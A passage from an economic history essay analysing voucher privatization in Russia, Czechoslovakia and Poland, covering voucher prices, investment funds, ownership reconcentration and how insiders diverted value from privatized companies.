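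Only 18 percent of respondents had put their voucher directly into a company, and more than half of those had chosen their own employer. The program's designers had hoped that letting people choose would draw them in, and many did take an interest. But fewer than one in ten respondents became the kind of owner the scheme seemed to promise, a citizen with shares in a company picked from all of Russian industry.

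### What a voucher was worth

The price swung widely. The dollar figures here are approximate, at the exchange rates of the day.

| Date | Rubles | Dollars | Political background |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2, 1992 | 9,200 | 30 | Second day of the program |
| March 22, 1993 | 3,950 | 6 | Conflict between Yeltsin and parliament |
| End of June 1993 | just over 10,000 | 10 | Yeltsin had won the April referendum |
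| Early November 1993 | 27,000 | over 20 | Yeltsin had disbanded parliament |
| March 25, 1994 | nearly 50,000 | 28 | Deadline extended to mid-1994 |
| June 1, 1994 | 20,000 | 10 | Dispute between the privatization agency and Moscow's mayor |

The November price comes from Boycko and colleagues, and the other ruble prices come from The Moscow Times. The voucher's price in rubles reached almost five times its face value, but its price in dollars never got back to the $33 that the face value was worth at the launch.

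Boycko and colleagues used the auction results to estimate how much bidders thought all of Russian industry was worth. By July 1993, companies making up about 15 percent of industry had auctioned about 20 percent of their shares, or about 3 percent of all industrial equity. Buyers had paid about 15 million vouchers for these shares, worth at most $10 each, or $150 million in total. If 3 percent of industry was worth $150 million, all of it was worth $5 billion. Other assumptions raise the total to $10 billion, still about the value of one large American corporation. The true total would have been higher, because the sample included none of the most valuable natural resource industries.

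Individual companies were also valued very low. ZIL was valued at $16 million. Uralmash, a maker of heavy machinery with 34,000 workers, was valued at $4 million, less than a Moscow chocolate factory with 1,500. Russian manufacturers had a market value of about $100 per employee, compared with about $100,000 for American ones.

Boycko and colleagues consider three explanations for the thousandfold difference. The first is that the factories were obsolete, which they accept in part. Russian wages were about a tenth of Western wages in purchasing power, so companies might reasonably be worth a tenth as much per worker, but that still leaves a factor of 100 to explain. They reject the idea that Russians were too poor to pay more, since perhaps $15 billion had left the country in 1992 and foreigners were free to bid. At $10 each, all 148 million vouchers would have cost about $1.5 billion, a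 tenth of that sum.

The remaining explanation for the low share prices is expropriation. Investors expected workers to take the profits as wages and benefits, managers to sell assets cheaply to their own businesses, and the government to take much of the rest through taxes and regulation. If this explanation is right, investors expected outside shareholders to lose about 99 percent of what their shares should have been worth.

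The expected loss of 99 percent is probably too high. Boycko and colleagues convert wages at purchasing power parity, about 300 rubles to the dollar, but share prices at the market exchange rate, about 1,000 rubles to the dollar in mid-1993. At the market rate, Russian wages were about a thirtieth of Western ones. The unexplained factor then falls from 100 to about 30, and the expected loss to about 97 percent, which still implies extraordinary distrust.

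### Need, distrust, ignorance and managers

People can sell cheaply without making a mistake. A claim that pays $100 a year forever is worth 100/r dollars to someone who discounts the future at a yearly rate r. A holder with unpaid bills might discount at 50 percent and value the claim at $200, while a buyer with savings might discount at 10 percent and value it at $1,000. If they agree on $500, the holder gains $300, the buyer gains $500, and the claim moves from the poorer person to the richer one.

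With many sellers and few buyers, the price will be close to $200 and the buyer will get nearly all of the gain. If buyers compete, the price will rise toward $1,000. An open market can therefore get the seller a much better price, as Boycko and colleagues hoped, but ownership becomes concentrated either way. A loan might prevent the sale, because a holder who could borrow against the claim at 10 percent would not need to sell it to pay the bills.

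Urgent need was probably not the main reason vouchers sold for so little, although many Russians were short of money in 1992 because inflation had wiped out their savings. At the end of June 1993 a voucher sold for about a sixth of a month's pay in manufacturing, too little to solve many families' problems. One Moscow trader told The Moscow Times that parents were usually poorer than their grown children and took their vouchers more seriously. Above all, sellers' need cannot explain why buyers with money abroad did not bid the price up.

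Distrust can explain the low prices, because it affects both buyers and sellers. If everyone expects only $10 of the $100 to reach ordinary shareholders, the claim is worth $20 to the holder and $100 to the buyer. The price falls by nine-tenths, and the holder still sells. Sellers gave pollsters this reason, saying they distrusted the government's advice to invest. "Nothing would come of it anyway," said a 25-year-old woman who had given her voucher to her mother.

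The price swings are better evidence than the interviews. Russian factories did not become twice as productive in the weeks after the April referendum, but the voucher roughly doubled in value. The decree that extended the deadline raised the price by half in a single day. If investors expect to lose 99 percent of a company's value, news that they may lose only 98 percent is enough to double what they will pay. (A high discount rate does some of the same work. Investors who demanded 50 percent a year instead of 10 would pay a fifth as much, though they would demand it partly because they feared expropriation.)

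Almost nobody knew much about the companies being sold. *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*, in The Irish Times, quotes a pensioner who had traded shares and vouchers from a folding table and "never saw a prospectus or company representative". Even large investors usually handed in their vouchers without naming a price, because they had no idea what the companies were worth and thought the shares cheap enough anyway. Ignorance lowers prices when buyers suspect that someone else knows more. Otherwise it may not, since uninformed people can be too hopeful as easily as too gloomy. The managers of a Moscow hotel evidently tried to exploit buyers' ignorance by disguising its name before the auction, presumably so that they could buy more of it themselves, but the price was high anyway.

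Managers also had a reason to pay more than anyone else for their workers' shares. In the example, a worker who expects $10 a year and discounts at 50 percent will sell for anything above $20. An outside investor who expects the same $10 but discounts at 10 percent will pay up to $100. A manager who can decide where the entire $100 a year goes might pay up to $1,000. Distrust lowers the price of a claim when everyone shares it, but if one person has much less to fear than the others, that person tends to end up with the claim.

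Management teams typically got 5 to 10 percent of their companies through the privatization scheme. But in a small early survey by the researcher Joseph Blasi, they already held 17 percent on average, because they had bought more shares from workers and at auctions, sometimes with loans from the company. Workers and managers together owned about 70 percent, and outside investors owned 14 percent. Many managers also persuaded workers to let them control the workers' votes, informally or through trusts, so the managers' power grew faster than their shareholdings.

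Some workers may have sold under pressure, since a worker whose boss wants to buy has an obvious reason not to refuse. The surveys show that managers bought shares, but they can't show how freely workers sold, because they record who owned the shares and rely on what managers told the interviewers.

### Was selling a mistake?

Selling was clearly not a mistake for people who would otherwise have left their vouchers unused. Whether it was a mistake for the others depends on when they sold and what they would have bought instead.

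A voucher sold for about $6 in March 1993 and about $28 a year later. No ordinary need for cash could justify giving up that return, but nobody knew in March 1993 that Yeltsin would win both the referendum and his fight with parliament. If he had lost, vouchers might have become worthless. Holding too long was also risky, because the price fell by more than half between its peak in March 1994 and June.

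Selling a voucher for $10 was sensible for someone who would otherwise have exchanged it for shares in a typical factory. A person who discounts future income at 50 percent a year should give up $10 for shares only if they will pay at least $5 a year, or will later sell for enough to make up the difference. Boycko and colleagues wrote that few companies expected to pay dividends soon. The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization* reported that ZIL's shareholders were angry at their 1994 meeting because they had received none.

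Oil and gas shares looked more promising. *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*, a Moscow Times editorial from June 1994, expected them to do well within perhaps two years and warned that it was too early to call the program a failure. People who sold vouchers they could have exchanged for these shares may have given up a lot. But many energy companies offered the public only token stakes, and in 1995 the government let a few bankers acquire some of the best stakes it had kept.

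People who sold their vouchers gave up a possible say in companies as well as income. A single voucher carried almost no influence, so its owner had no reason to charge extra for it. But investors who gathered thousands of vouchers could win a large block of votes, which gave them a say in who ran a company and where its profits went. Each sale could make sense for the seller and still help transfer control of a company to someone who paid nothing extra for it.

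### Would anything else have been better?

The designers argue that the realistic alternatives to vouchers were worse. Ordinary sales were extremely slow. Only 70 enterprises passed into private hands in 1991, according to *Voucher Privatization in Russia* (1994), and Russia had more than 25,000 to privatize. Boycko and colleagues calculated that at a few sales a month, selling them all would have taken a century. With vouchers, between 12,000 and 14,000 medium-sized and large companies became private by June 1994. Cash sales would hardly have been more equal, since most of the private money belonged to black-market businessmen and former communist officials.

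Vouchers also made the reform hard to reverse. A less reformist government took office at the beginning of 1993, but it could not stop privatization without making the vouchers that nearly every Russian had just received worthless. Boycko and colleagues feared that slower privatization would leave less to distribute, because managers had already begun under Gorbachev's reforms to move state assets into private firms they controlled, often at a fraction of their value.

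These are strong arguments for giving out vouchers quickly, but much weaker ones for letting people sell them at once. Czechoslovakia also distributed vouchers quickly, but it prohibited trading them. The case for free sale depends on the other arguments, that the poor would have sold illegally at worse prices and that companies needed large shareholders.

The argument from theft is also weak because the program usually left the same managers in charge. Privatization changed whom they could steal from but did little to stop them. Boycko and colleagues themselves expected managers to keep taking wealth from shareholders after privatization, and used this to explain the low prices.

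Critics judged the program by its social promises. Supyan recounts in the journal *Demokratizatsiya* that these included distributing state property on the basis of social justice and creating a large middle class of owners. By mid-1994 about 40 million Russians owned shares in a company or a fund, more than in the United States, but that total includes people with one nearly worthless share as well as people with a tenth of a factory. Stanislav Shatalin, an economist who had helped write a reform plan under Gorbachev, said that privatization had achieved neither its social nor its economic goals. Others complained that it had excluded too many of the best companies.

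Kapstein and Milanovic, in *Dividing the Spoils*, question whether fast privatization was worth the harm it did. In their model, a government needs the support of either managers and workers or people who live on public payments, such as pensioners. It can privatize slowly, limit asset stripping and keep enough tax revenue to pay decent pensions, as they say Poland did. Or it can win over managers and workers by giving assets away, as in Russia. Boycko and his coauthors would answer that managers were too strong for Russia to follow Poland's course. If they are right, a different voucher would have changed who sold and at what price, but it could not have protected the remaining owners from their companies' managers.

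## Funds that gathered the claims: Czech vouchers, Russian funds and Poland's state-designed alternative

In the 1994 poll, 28 percent of Russians had given their voucher to a fund in return for shares in it. In Czechoslovakia, where nobody could legally sell voucher points for cash, funds collected 72 percent of all points in the first wave of privatization. People who used a fund still had claims equal to those of its other clients, but the fund's managers chose the companies and cast the votes.

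### Why people delegated

In the Czechoslovak auction, a booklet of 1,000 points bought 30 shares at the opening price, and holders could choose among 1,491 companies. To choose well, they had to study firms whose accounts came from a planned economy. That work was more worthwhile for a fund investing millions of points than for a person with 1,000. Svejnar and Singer (1994), in *Using vouchers to privatize an economy*, read the funds' popularity as a sign that people wanted to spread their risk when information was limited and distorted.

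Spreading an investment across many companies can greatly reduce its risk. Suppose the eventual values of companies vary independently, with a standard deviation as large as the average value. Someone who puts everything into one company faces a standard deviation of 100 percent of the average value. With equal amounts in 25 companies it falls to 20 percent, and with 400 companies to 5 percent. Real companies share one economy, so the true reduction is smaller. An individual could have managed 25 companies with some effort, but only a fund could offer hundreds.

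One booklet among 8.57 million carried as little influence as a single Russian voucher, but the funds combined booklets into large blocks. According to *Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation* (Šuterová, 2020), ten management companies ran funds with 67 percent of the points that all funds had collected, or about 48 percent of all points in the country, before anyone had traded any shares. In the second wave, which only the Czech Republic held because the federation had split, the ten largest managers had about a third of all points.

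### Five rounds of bidding

Every adult could buy a booklet for 1,000 crowns, a little less than a third of the average monthly wage. The shares offered in the first wave had a book value of 300 billion crowns (about $11 billion), or 35,000 crowns per booklet.

Holders first decided whether to give their points to one or more funds. Then, in May 1992, the bidding began. Officials set a price in points for each company's shares, individuals and funds submitted bids, and one of three things happened:

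- If people bid for fewer shares than were on offer, they all got what they had asked for. Officials then cut the price of the remaining shares for the next round.
- If they bid for up to 25 percent too many, individuals got everything they had asked for and the funds divided the rest in proportion to their bids. Each fund had to get at least 80 percent of its bid.
- If demand was higher than that, nobody got any shares. Officials returned the points and raised the price.

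All shares started at about 33 points. In the second round prices ranged from 10 to 400 points, and in the third round officials cut the price of the least popular shares to about one point each. They adjusted prices largely by intuition and deliberately did not say how many rounds there would be. By December, after five rounds, 92.8 percent of the shares had been sold.

Svejnar and Singer found that the funds used up their points faster than individuals did, even though prices fell on average after the second round and fell sharply after the third. Individuals who waited therefore got more shares for their points. This comparison ignores the quality of the shares, but it gives little support to the idea that people who delegated got more skilled bidding.

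### Kožený's promise

The most famous fund manager was Viktor Kožený, a Czech-born Harvard graduate in his late twenties. His Harvard funds had no connection with the university. He promised clients that after a year and a day they could cash out for ten times what their booklet had cost. More than 800,000 people gave him their points. Other funds made similar offers, and their advertising helped persuade most adults to join a program that had attracted little interest.

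The promise was more plausible than it sounds, because ten times the cost was about 10,000 crowns, less than a third of the average book value behind each booklet. It worked as a guaranteed minimum price. If the shares turned out to be valuable, clients would keep them and Kožený would owe nothing. If they turned out to be nearly worthless, 800,000 clients could demand about 8 billion crowns, or $290 million, just when the funds were least able to pay, since their main assets were those same shares.

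It also gave people something close to the cash sale the law prohibited, since they could hand over their points and expect payment in a year. Many of them would presumably have sold under Russian rules.

Kožený later moved to the Bahamas, and the Harvard funds became part of a holding company whose small shareholders struggled to recover anything. A Prague court convicted him of fraud in his absence in 2010.

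### What a fund manager stood to gain

Most Czech and Slovak funds were corporations that citizens legally owned as shareholders. But a separate management company, usually owned by a bank or other sponsor of the fund, made the decisions under a contract (*Voucher funds in transitional economies*). The management company could charge 2 percent of the fund's value a year. The funds under one management company could together own at most 20 percent of any firm.

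These two rules gave fund managers little to gain from honest work. Suppose a fund manager spends years improving a firm and raises its value by 100 million crowns. The fund's 20 percent stake gains 20 million, and the manager's fee rises by 400,000 crowns a year. Other shareholders get the remaining 80 million. If the manager instead diverts one million crowns from the fund, he gains as much as he would from two and a half years of the extra fee. Šuterová concludes that active, honest management could not pay for itself in the long run.

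The 20 percent cap was supposed to prevent funds from dominating companies, but the funds also treated it as a target. Between the end of 1992 and mid-1994, they mostly sold their small stakes and built up others to the 20 percent maximum. Three cooperating funds could then control a majority.

Banks had their own reasons to neglect their funds' shareholders. Financial institutions had founded 11 of the 13 largest first-wave funds, partly because people already knew and trusted their savings bank. A bank owned little of its fund but earned interest and fees from the firms in the fund's portfolio. It could use the fund's votes to win their business, and a fund with small stakes in many firms gave the bank more potential customers. Banks also had a reason to keep lending to failing firms, because cutting off credit might wipe out their funds' shares in those firms.

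Bank funds also bought shares in their parent banks and in other banks, which protected the banks from takeovers. The state still held large stakes in several of these banks, so it kept influence, through the banks and their funds, over some of the companies it had supposedly handed to citizens.

### Giving up the license

A Czech fund could escape nearly all regulation, including the 20 percent cap, by giving up its license and becoming an ordinary holding company. Its shareholders had to approve the change, but so few came to meetings that a group with as little as 10 percent of the votes could often pass the resolution.

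If such a group controlled a fund that owned 20 percent of a firm, the group's own economic interest in the firm was only 2 percent. It would lose 2 of every 100 crowns that left the firm, but could gain all 100 if the money went to a business of its own.

By market value, 28 percent of the first-wave funds and 21 percent of the second-wave funds became holding companies. The authorities had to take over another 21 percent of the second-wave funds, mostly because someone had siphoned off their assets. Conversion does not prove theft, since some managers may only have wanted larger stakes. But about two-fifths of the second-wave funds by value had either failed or were no longer bound by the rules that protected their shareholders.

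### How much of the loss was theft?

Šuterová thinks the funds deserve a better reputation. She studied the daily share prices of 149 Czech funds from October 1993 to the end of 1999. Of these, 27 had been involved in fraud. Her test uses a standard model of share returns:

fund's return − interest rate = α + β × (market's return − interest rate) + random error

If α is about 0 and β is about 1, a fund has done about as well as the whole stock market. Most of the funds fit this pattern, and Šuterová concludes that looting was the exception.

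The test is not very good at detecting looting, however. Only 40 percent of the funds known to be fraudulent failed it, along with 15 percent of the others. The market is also a poor benchmark, because insiders were emptying many of the listed companies too, so a fund could keep up with the market while both lost value. And if investors expected theft from the beginning, a fund's shares would have been cheap from the first day of trading, and its later returns could look ordinary.

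The funds' shares were in fact cheap. During the 1990s many Czech funds traded at 20 to 70 percent less than the reported value of the shares they held. This gap is called a discount to net asset value. Critics often treat it as a measure of expected theft, but fees can produce a large discount without any dishonesty. Suppose a fund lasts forever, pays its shareholders a fraction d of its assets each year, and pays its manager a fraction f. Everything that leaves the fund goes to one or the other, so the shareholders' part of the assets is worth

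d / (d + f)

With a fee of 2 percent and dividends of 6 percent, the fund's shares are worth 75 percent of its assets. If dividends are only 2 percent, the shares are worth half of the assets, and at 1 percent they are worth a third. According to *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization*, dividends in both Russia and the Czech Republic were extremely low. An honest Czech fund that charged the full legal fee could therefore have cost its shareholders half of their claim or more. The formula assumes that shareholders can never make the fund sell its assets and return the money, which was nearly true for small shareholders before 1998.

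Šuterová's results do suggest that better rules helped. In most funds the pattern of returns changed in 1998, when the country tightened its fund laws. Afterwards, returns were generally higher relative to the market, and prices fluctuated less.

### How quickly ownership became concentrated

Kočenda's *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance* provides the best measure of speed. He followed 645 Czech companies, nearly 40 percent of those in the voucher program, from 1996 to 1999, using a commercial database and state property fund records.

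| Measure | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Average stake of the largest owner | 38.9% | 52.0% |
| Average combined stake of the five largest owners | 57.4% | 69.2% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Companies whose largest owner had 35% or less | 317 | 151 |

(The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared ownership shares. It is 1 if one owner has everything and close to 0 if millions of people have equal stakes.)

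The largest owner's stake in the average company grew by more than 4 percentage points a year and reached a majority by 1999. But much of the concentration had happened before Kočenda's data begin. The voucher program officially ended in early 1995, and by 1996 the largest owner already held almost 40 percent of the average company.

Funds were still gathering shares in these years. Where an investment fund was the largest owner, its average stake rose from 27.9 to 45.9 percent. But industrial companies gained the most overall, and 78 percent of the firms that had one as their largest owner in 1996 still did in 1999. Many citizens' shares had apparently passed through a fund before reaching a permanent controlling owner.

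Kočenda also looked at 105 companies outside the voucher program. Their ownership was less concentrated on average, so starting with millions of equal claims did not leave companies more widely owned than other methods did. This comparison group is small and may differ from the voucher companies in other ways.

The figures have two opposing biases. Kočenda had to count a bank and its fund as separate owners even when they voted together, which makes control look more dispersed than it was. But the largest owner was sometimes the state, and the shares it had never given away do not show that citizens lost anything. A fund's large stake is not a loss for its clients either, as long as they still own the fund and receive its profits. However, of the more than seven million Czechs who became shareholders through the program, only about five million remained shareholders by 1999.

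Russia's reformers had hoped that large owners would improve companies, but in the Czech data Kočenda found that greater ownership concentration by itself did not explain changes in profits, sales or the other performance measures he examined. His findings give little support to the argument that reconcentration is worth accepting because it improves management.

### Russia's funds had the opposite problem

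Russian funds gained far less power. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 of them for *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*. These funds made up 69 percent of the sector by size and held shares in about 5,000 companies. The survey found that they had little influence on how the companies were run and could rarely get a manager replaced.

One reason is that the funds got few shares for their vouchers. They collected 23.2 percent of all vouchers but acquired only 5.7 percent of the ownership of the privatized companies, according to *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*. The funds had to bid at the open auctions, where shares cost much more than in the closed sales to workers and managers.

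The funds also spread their holdings thinly. *Data on Size Distribution of Russian Voucher Funds' Ownership Stakes* shows that 57 percent of their stakes were below 5 percent of a company's shares, and another 20 percent were between 5 and 10 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of the stakes were above 25 percent. Many funds traded shares with one another to build larger blocks, but managers seldom sold theirs, which limited how large the blocks could get.

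The funds also knew little about what they owned. Almost half of the fund managers regularly received financial data from only some of their companies or from none, according to *Access to Enterprise Financial Data*. A third of them thought the data they got was poor, and fewer than one in a hundred thought it was good. When funds did form an alliance, it was usually with the company's existing managers, whom they were supposed to supervise.

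Delegation therefore failed Russians and Czechs for nearly opposite reasons. Czech fund managers had enough power over companies to make abuse profitable, while Russian funds, even honest ones, had too little power to protect their clients from the people who ran the companies. The survey cannot show how many funds were honest with their clients.

It also leaves out firms that no longer existed, including some that had collected vouchers without a license, sold them and disappeared. First-time investors had trouble telling these firms from licensed funds because both had offices and advertisements. Clients of the unlicensed firms lost everything at once, while clients of licensed funds usually kept a share in something, even if it paid little.

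MMM, which people often mention alongside these funds, was a pyramid scheme. From February 1994 Sergei Mavrodi's company sold its own shares to the public at prices it set, and by July the price had risen more than a hundredfold. MMM had no business that could earn such returns, and it used money from new buyers to pay people who cashed out.

A hundredfold rise in six months means the price more than doubles every month. If everyone cashed out after six months, 100,000 early buyers would need 10 million new ones who each put in the same amount. MMM collapsed at the end of July 1994, and estimates of how many people lost money range from a few million to more than ten million. Mavrodi won a seat in parliament that autumn.

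The MMM group also had a licensed voucher fund, which adds to the confusion. But the pyramid mostly took people's savings, not their claims on Russian industry, so it is poor evidence about what voucher funds did. It is still relevant because people who sold their vouchers at a reasonable price and put the money into MMM lost the money as well as the claim.

### Poland designs the funds first

Poland's government wanted to avoid leaving the funds to chance. It set up 15 National Investment Funds itself, at the end of 1994, and gave them stakes in 512 state companies that had agreed to take part. Błaszczyk, Górzyński and colleagues (2001), in *Secondary Privatization in Poland (Part II)*, describe how it divided each company's shares:

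| Holder | Share of each company |
|---|---|
| One lead fund | 33% |
| The other 14 funds together | 27% |
| Employees, free of charge | 15% |
| The state | 25% |

The lead fund was supposed to have a large enough stake to supervise the company, which Czech funds often lacked because of their 20 percent limit. Each fund was the lead shareholder in about 34 companies and held small stakes in almost all the others. Most funds hired a professional management firm, chosen by public tender from Polish and foreign banks, consultants and fund managers.

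From November 1995, every adult Polish citizen could collect a certificate for a nominal fee and later exchange it for one share in each of the 15 funds, without having to choose among them. More than 95 percent of the 27.8 million people entitled to a certificate collected one. Each certificate carried a claim to the same portfolio, so luck in picking companies could not make the claims unequal.

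The managers were expensive. Each firm received $2.5 million to $3 million in cash in the first year. It would also earn shares in its fund, equal to 1 percent of the total for every year of service and another 0.5 percent a year at the end. Over a ten-year contract that came to 15 percent of the fund, which the government set aside from the beginning, leaving 85 percent for the certificates. Since the funds held 60 percent of each company, citizens had an equal claim on only 51 percent of the companies in the program.

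They could also sell their certificates immediately. Nobody could transfer the right to collect a certificate, but the certificate itself belonged to whoever held it, and trading began the day distribution did. Trading moved onto the Warsaw Stock Exchange in July 1996. Anyone who bought many certificates would later own a large part of each of the 15 funds.

For a while this had little effect on control, because the state voted on behalf of people who had not yet exchanged their certificates. That ended when the certificates expired at the end of 1998. Private institutions, mainly banks, insurers and foreign investment firms, then bought fund shares more aggressively and put their own people on the supervisory boards. Within about a year, shareholders had replaced the management firms of 14 of the 15 funds.

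The state did not resist. It still had almost 16 percent of the shares, mainly those reserved for the managers. Błaszczyk and colleagues mention an "unwritten agreement" under which the state's representatives voted with the leading shareholders. An investor with 20 percent of a fund could then count on about 36 percent of the votes, which would usually be enough for control.

The change of control did not make the funds more attractive to other investors. By September 1999 their shares traded on average 60 percent below the value of their assets. In some accounts, prices stayed near asset value until late 1998 and then fell because of the fights for control, while in others the discounts were already large during the first two years of trading. If the discounts did appear that early, high costs and weak results probably mattered more than the takeovers.

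### Did the stricter design work?

Poland seems to have had much less fraud. No wave of looting like the Czech one had come to light there by the end of the 1990s. But the two countries differed in several ways. Poland's program covered only 512 companies, which made up about a tenth of the economy, while the Czech program covered more than 1,500. The Polish state also kept control of the funds for their first four years.

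Poland and the Czech Republic also regulated their securities markets differently. Both countries modeled their company laws on Germany's and gave small shareholders weak protection. But Poland had a securities commission from the beginning. It required investors to disclose large stakes, and anyone who took control of a listed company had to offer to buy out the other shareholders. The Czech Republic had no such commission until 1998, and most share trades took place off the exchange at prices that nobody had to publish.

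Poland's design did not prevent reconcentration. In *Changes in Ownership Concentration in Mass Privatised Firms*, Grosfeld and Hashi (2007) compared companies in the Czech and Polish programs and found that their ownership was "remarkably similar" four to five years after the initial distribution. The largest owner's stake had risen significantly in both countries.

This comparison makes the Polish plan look worse than it was, because the plan deliberately gave every company a 33 percent owner. If all Poles had kept their certificates, each company's dominant shareholder would have belonged equally to everyone. The more serious failure was in the funds themselves, where private investors bought enough shares to take control as soon as the state stepped back.

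*The emergence of large shareholders in mass privatized firms* (Grosfeld and Hashi, 2005) reports that Czech investors were less likely to increase their stakes in companies that had performed badly, while in Poland past performance made no difference. Grosfeld and Hashi see this as indirect evidence that better legal protection made Polish investors more willing to take on weak companies. The difference could also result from the Polish program itself, which gave the funds a duty to restructure or sell their companies, good and bad alike.

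The evidence suggests that Poland's stricter design reduced fraud and delayed reconcentration by a few years. The delay helped citizens somewhat, since they could sell on a supervised exchange with published prices. But the design could not keep them as owners, because it did not stop them from selling.

A later Czech reform did more for people who had kept their fund shares. After 1998 many Czech funds became open-ended, which let shareholders return their shares to the fund in exchange for their part of its assets. Managers then had to satisfy shareholders or lose their money, and a large discount could not last, because anyone could buy the cheap shares and redeem them at full value. By September 1999 the surviving Czech funds typically traded at about 20 percent below the value of their assets, a third of the Polish discount. The largest, the Restitution Fund, had more than doubled in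 price since 1994, but Czechs who had sold by then got none of that gain.

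## How insiders emptied companies that citizens still owned

Russians and Czechs who kept their shares, directly or through a fund, still depended on the people who ran the companies. Those people seldom needed to take the shares, because they could take the profits before shareholders received them.

Oil companies give the best idea of how much investors expected to lose. Obsolete machinery could explain part of the low price of a Russian truck factory, but oil sells at a world price whoever pumps it. Yet *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes* (Fox and Heller, 2000) cites estimates that the stock market valued a barrel of Russian reserves at about a twentieth of the Western figure or less. One estimate from 1995 was 10 cents, against $5.50 for a barrel owned by a Western company. Political instability explains some of the gap, but Fox and Heller count bad corporate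 governance as another important cause.

### When diversion pays

Suppose the person who controls a company owns a fraction a of its shares and has to decide what to do with a dollar of profit. If the company pays the dollar out as a dividend, the controller receives a. If the controller instead diverts it to a private business, bribes, fees and hurried sales use up a fraction c, and the controller keeps 1 − c. Diverting pays whenever

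1 − c > a

If the controller owns 20 percent of the company and diverting money costs 30 cents on the dollar, the controller keeps 70 cents of each diverted dollar instead of receiving 20 cents as a dividend. The controller gains 50 cents, while the other shareholders lose 80.

A Russian management team that owned 10 percent of its company would gain from diverting profits unless it lost more than 90 cents of every dollar in the process. Even a majority owner may be tempted to do the same. Fox and Heller quote an investor who described a 51 percent stake in a Russian company as "a license to steal from the remaining 49%".

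Spreading shares evenly makes the problem worse because it leaves whoever runs the company with a small stake and gives the other owners little reason to investigate. An owner with a millionth of the shares gains only $1 by recovering $1 million for the company.

Courts can deter diversion by making it more expensive. To deter the controller with a 20 percent stake, the expected penalty must add 50 cents to the cost of each dollar diverted. If only one theft in 20 is punished, the penalty must be ten times the amount taken.

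### How the money left

The simplest method was for a company to sell its output cheaply to a firm that its controller owned. For example, an oil producer might spend $6 to pump a barrel and sell it for $7 to the controller's trading firm, which then exports it for $15. The producer's shareholders have a claim on $1 of profit, and the controller alone gets the other $8. Because every sale has a contract, the theft looks like poor business performance. The company could also buy supplies from the controller's firm at inflated prices.

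According to a 1997 press report that Fox and Heller quote, managers of nearly every Russian enterprise, or their families, had set up supposedly independent firms around it. Oil holding companies did much the same to their subsidiaries. A minority shareholder in one subsidiary, Tomskneft, complained that the parent took the profits and left the subsidiaries with the production costs and tax debts.

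Insiders could take more money than a company had earned by having it borrow. Cull, Matesova and Shirley (2001) found in *Ownership structure and the temptation to loot* that some privatized Czech firms borrowed heavily with no intention of repaying, and that the money went to private purposes. Larger firms had privileged access to credit from state-controlled banks, which had little incentive to make them repay.

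Suppose a debt-free company is worth 100 million crowns. If its controller borrows 80 million in the company's name and moves the money elsewhere, the shares are worth about 20 million. If the controller borrows 150 million and does the same, the shares are worth nothing and the bank loses 50 million. Where the state owns part of the bank, citizens lose money again as taxpayers.

Owning a large stake does not deter this kind of theft. Once a company owes more than it is worth, further borrowing costs the shareholders nothing, so even a sole owner gains by diverting the borrowed money. Cull and colleagues conclude that, in privatization, financial incentives and regulation matter as much as who owns the shares.

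Government officials can also benefit from a company's money. Regional officials controlled the oil company Tatneft, and according to a report that Fox and Heller cite, they had it borrow almost $800 million in 1997 alone to support the region's economy and the government's favored programs. Tatneft also had to make large loans to the regional government, which then ran out of money.

### How the shares lost their force

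Insiders could also dilute other shareholders' claims on a company's assets without removing the assets. In late 1997, insiders at Sidanko, another oil company, offered bonds that could be converted into shares. They offered the bonds only to themselves, at a nominal price. Conversion would have cut the other shareholders' stake to a third of its size without bringing the company any significant new assets.

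Russia's securities commission blocked the issue in early 1998, the first time it had intervened against such a scheme, and the insiders agreed to negotiate. But Sidanko's insiders apparently then forced the company into a fake bankruptcy. British Petroleum had paid $500 million for 10 percent of the company, and Fox and Heller wrote in 2000 that the bankruptcy seemed to have made that stake worthless. They had advised some of the minority shareholders, so they are not neutral about this case.

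A company could even erase a shareholder from its records. Krasnoyarsk Aluminum deleted the British company Trans World Group's 20 percent stake from its share register. The register was the only legal proof of ownership, so the deletion effectively wiped out the holding.

Other shareholders stayed on the register but could not use their votes:

- Western funds with more than 40 percent of the steelmaker Novolipetsk failed for several years to get anyone onto its board, although the voting rules should have guaranteed them some seats. They succeeded in 1998, after the general director changed sides.
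- A judge barred minority shareholders of the oil company Yukos from voting, on the grounds that they all planned to vote the same way and so must be an unregistered cartel. Nobody had invited them to the hearing. A second judge ruled that they could vote at one of the meetings, and the company ignored the ruling.
- The German majority owner of a gypsum plant, Kuban Gypsum-Knauf, fired its manager, who refused to leave. He hired Cossack guards, locked the owners out, held shareholder meetings of his own, diluted their stock and ignored dozens of court rulings. The owners got back in only after a commission headed by the prime minister stepped in.

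Most of these victims were foreign companies or funds, probably because they could hire lawyers and interest reporters, not because they lost the most. If a majority owner needed the prime minister's help to enter its own factory, a pensioner with a voucher's worth of shares had no realistic way to enforce shareholder rights. Managers may not have bothered to strike such small holders off the register, but when managers sold cheaply to firms they owned themselves, every shareholder lost in proportion to their stake.

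Nobody knows how common each method was. Managers hid profits from shareholders, tax collectors and criminal gangs. Fox and Heller, who consider most Russian company accounts of the period fictional, had to rely on surveys and press reports, which tend to feature the most dramatic cases.

### Value that nobody stole

Some of the missing money was wasted, and some went to workers. Voucher bidders had valued the truck maker ZIL at $16 million, but the land it occupied in south Moscow could have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars on the market. ZIL's shareholders could not count on that sum, because most privatized companies had no clear title to their land. Fox and Heller think closing the plant early and selling the land would probably have been best for shareholders.

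Moscow's city government raised its stake in ZIL to 60 percent, kept the old managers, and used the company's land to secure new credit. It also reportedly told city services to buy only ZIL vehicles. ZIL received an estimated $100 million in state aid after privatization and kept making trucks that few people wanted.

This may have been a good bargain for a family with a job at ZIL and a few of its shares, since the wages were worth more than the dividends were likely to be. But the effect was much like theft for citizens who owned shares and did not work there. The formula for diversion therefore misses some of what equal shareholders can lose, because a controller who takes nothing personally may still prefer jobs, votes or prestige to profit, and small shareholders cannot easily object.

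### Why the new owners did not demand law

The reformers had expected private owners to stop this. Shleifer and Vishny, who advised the Russian program, still argued in 1998 that privatization creates owners who then lobby the government for institutions that protect property.

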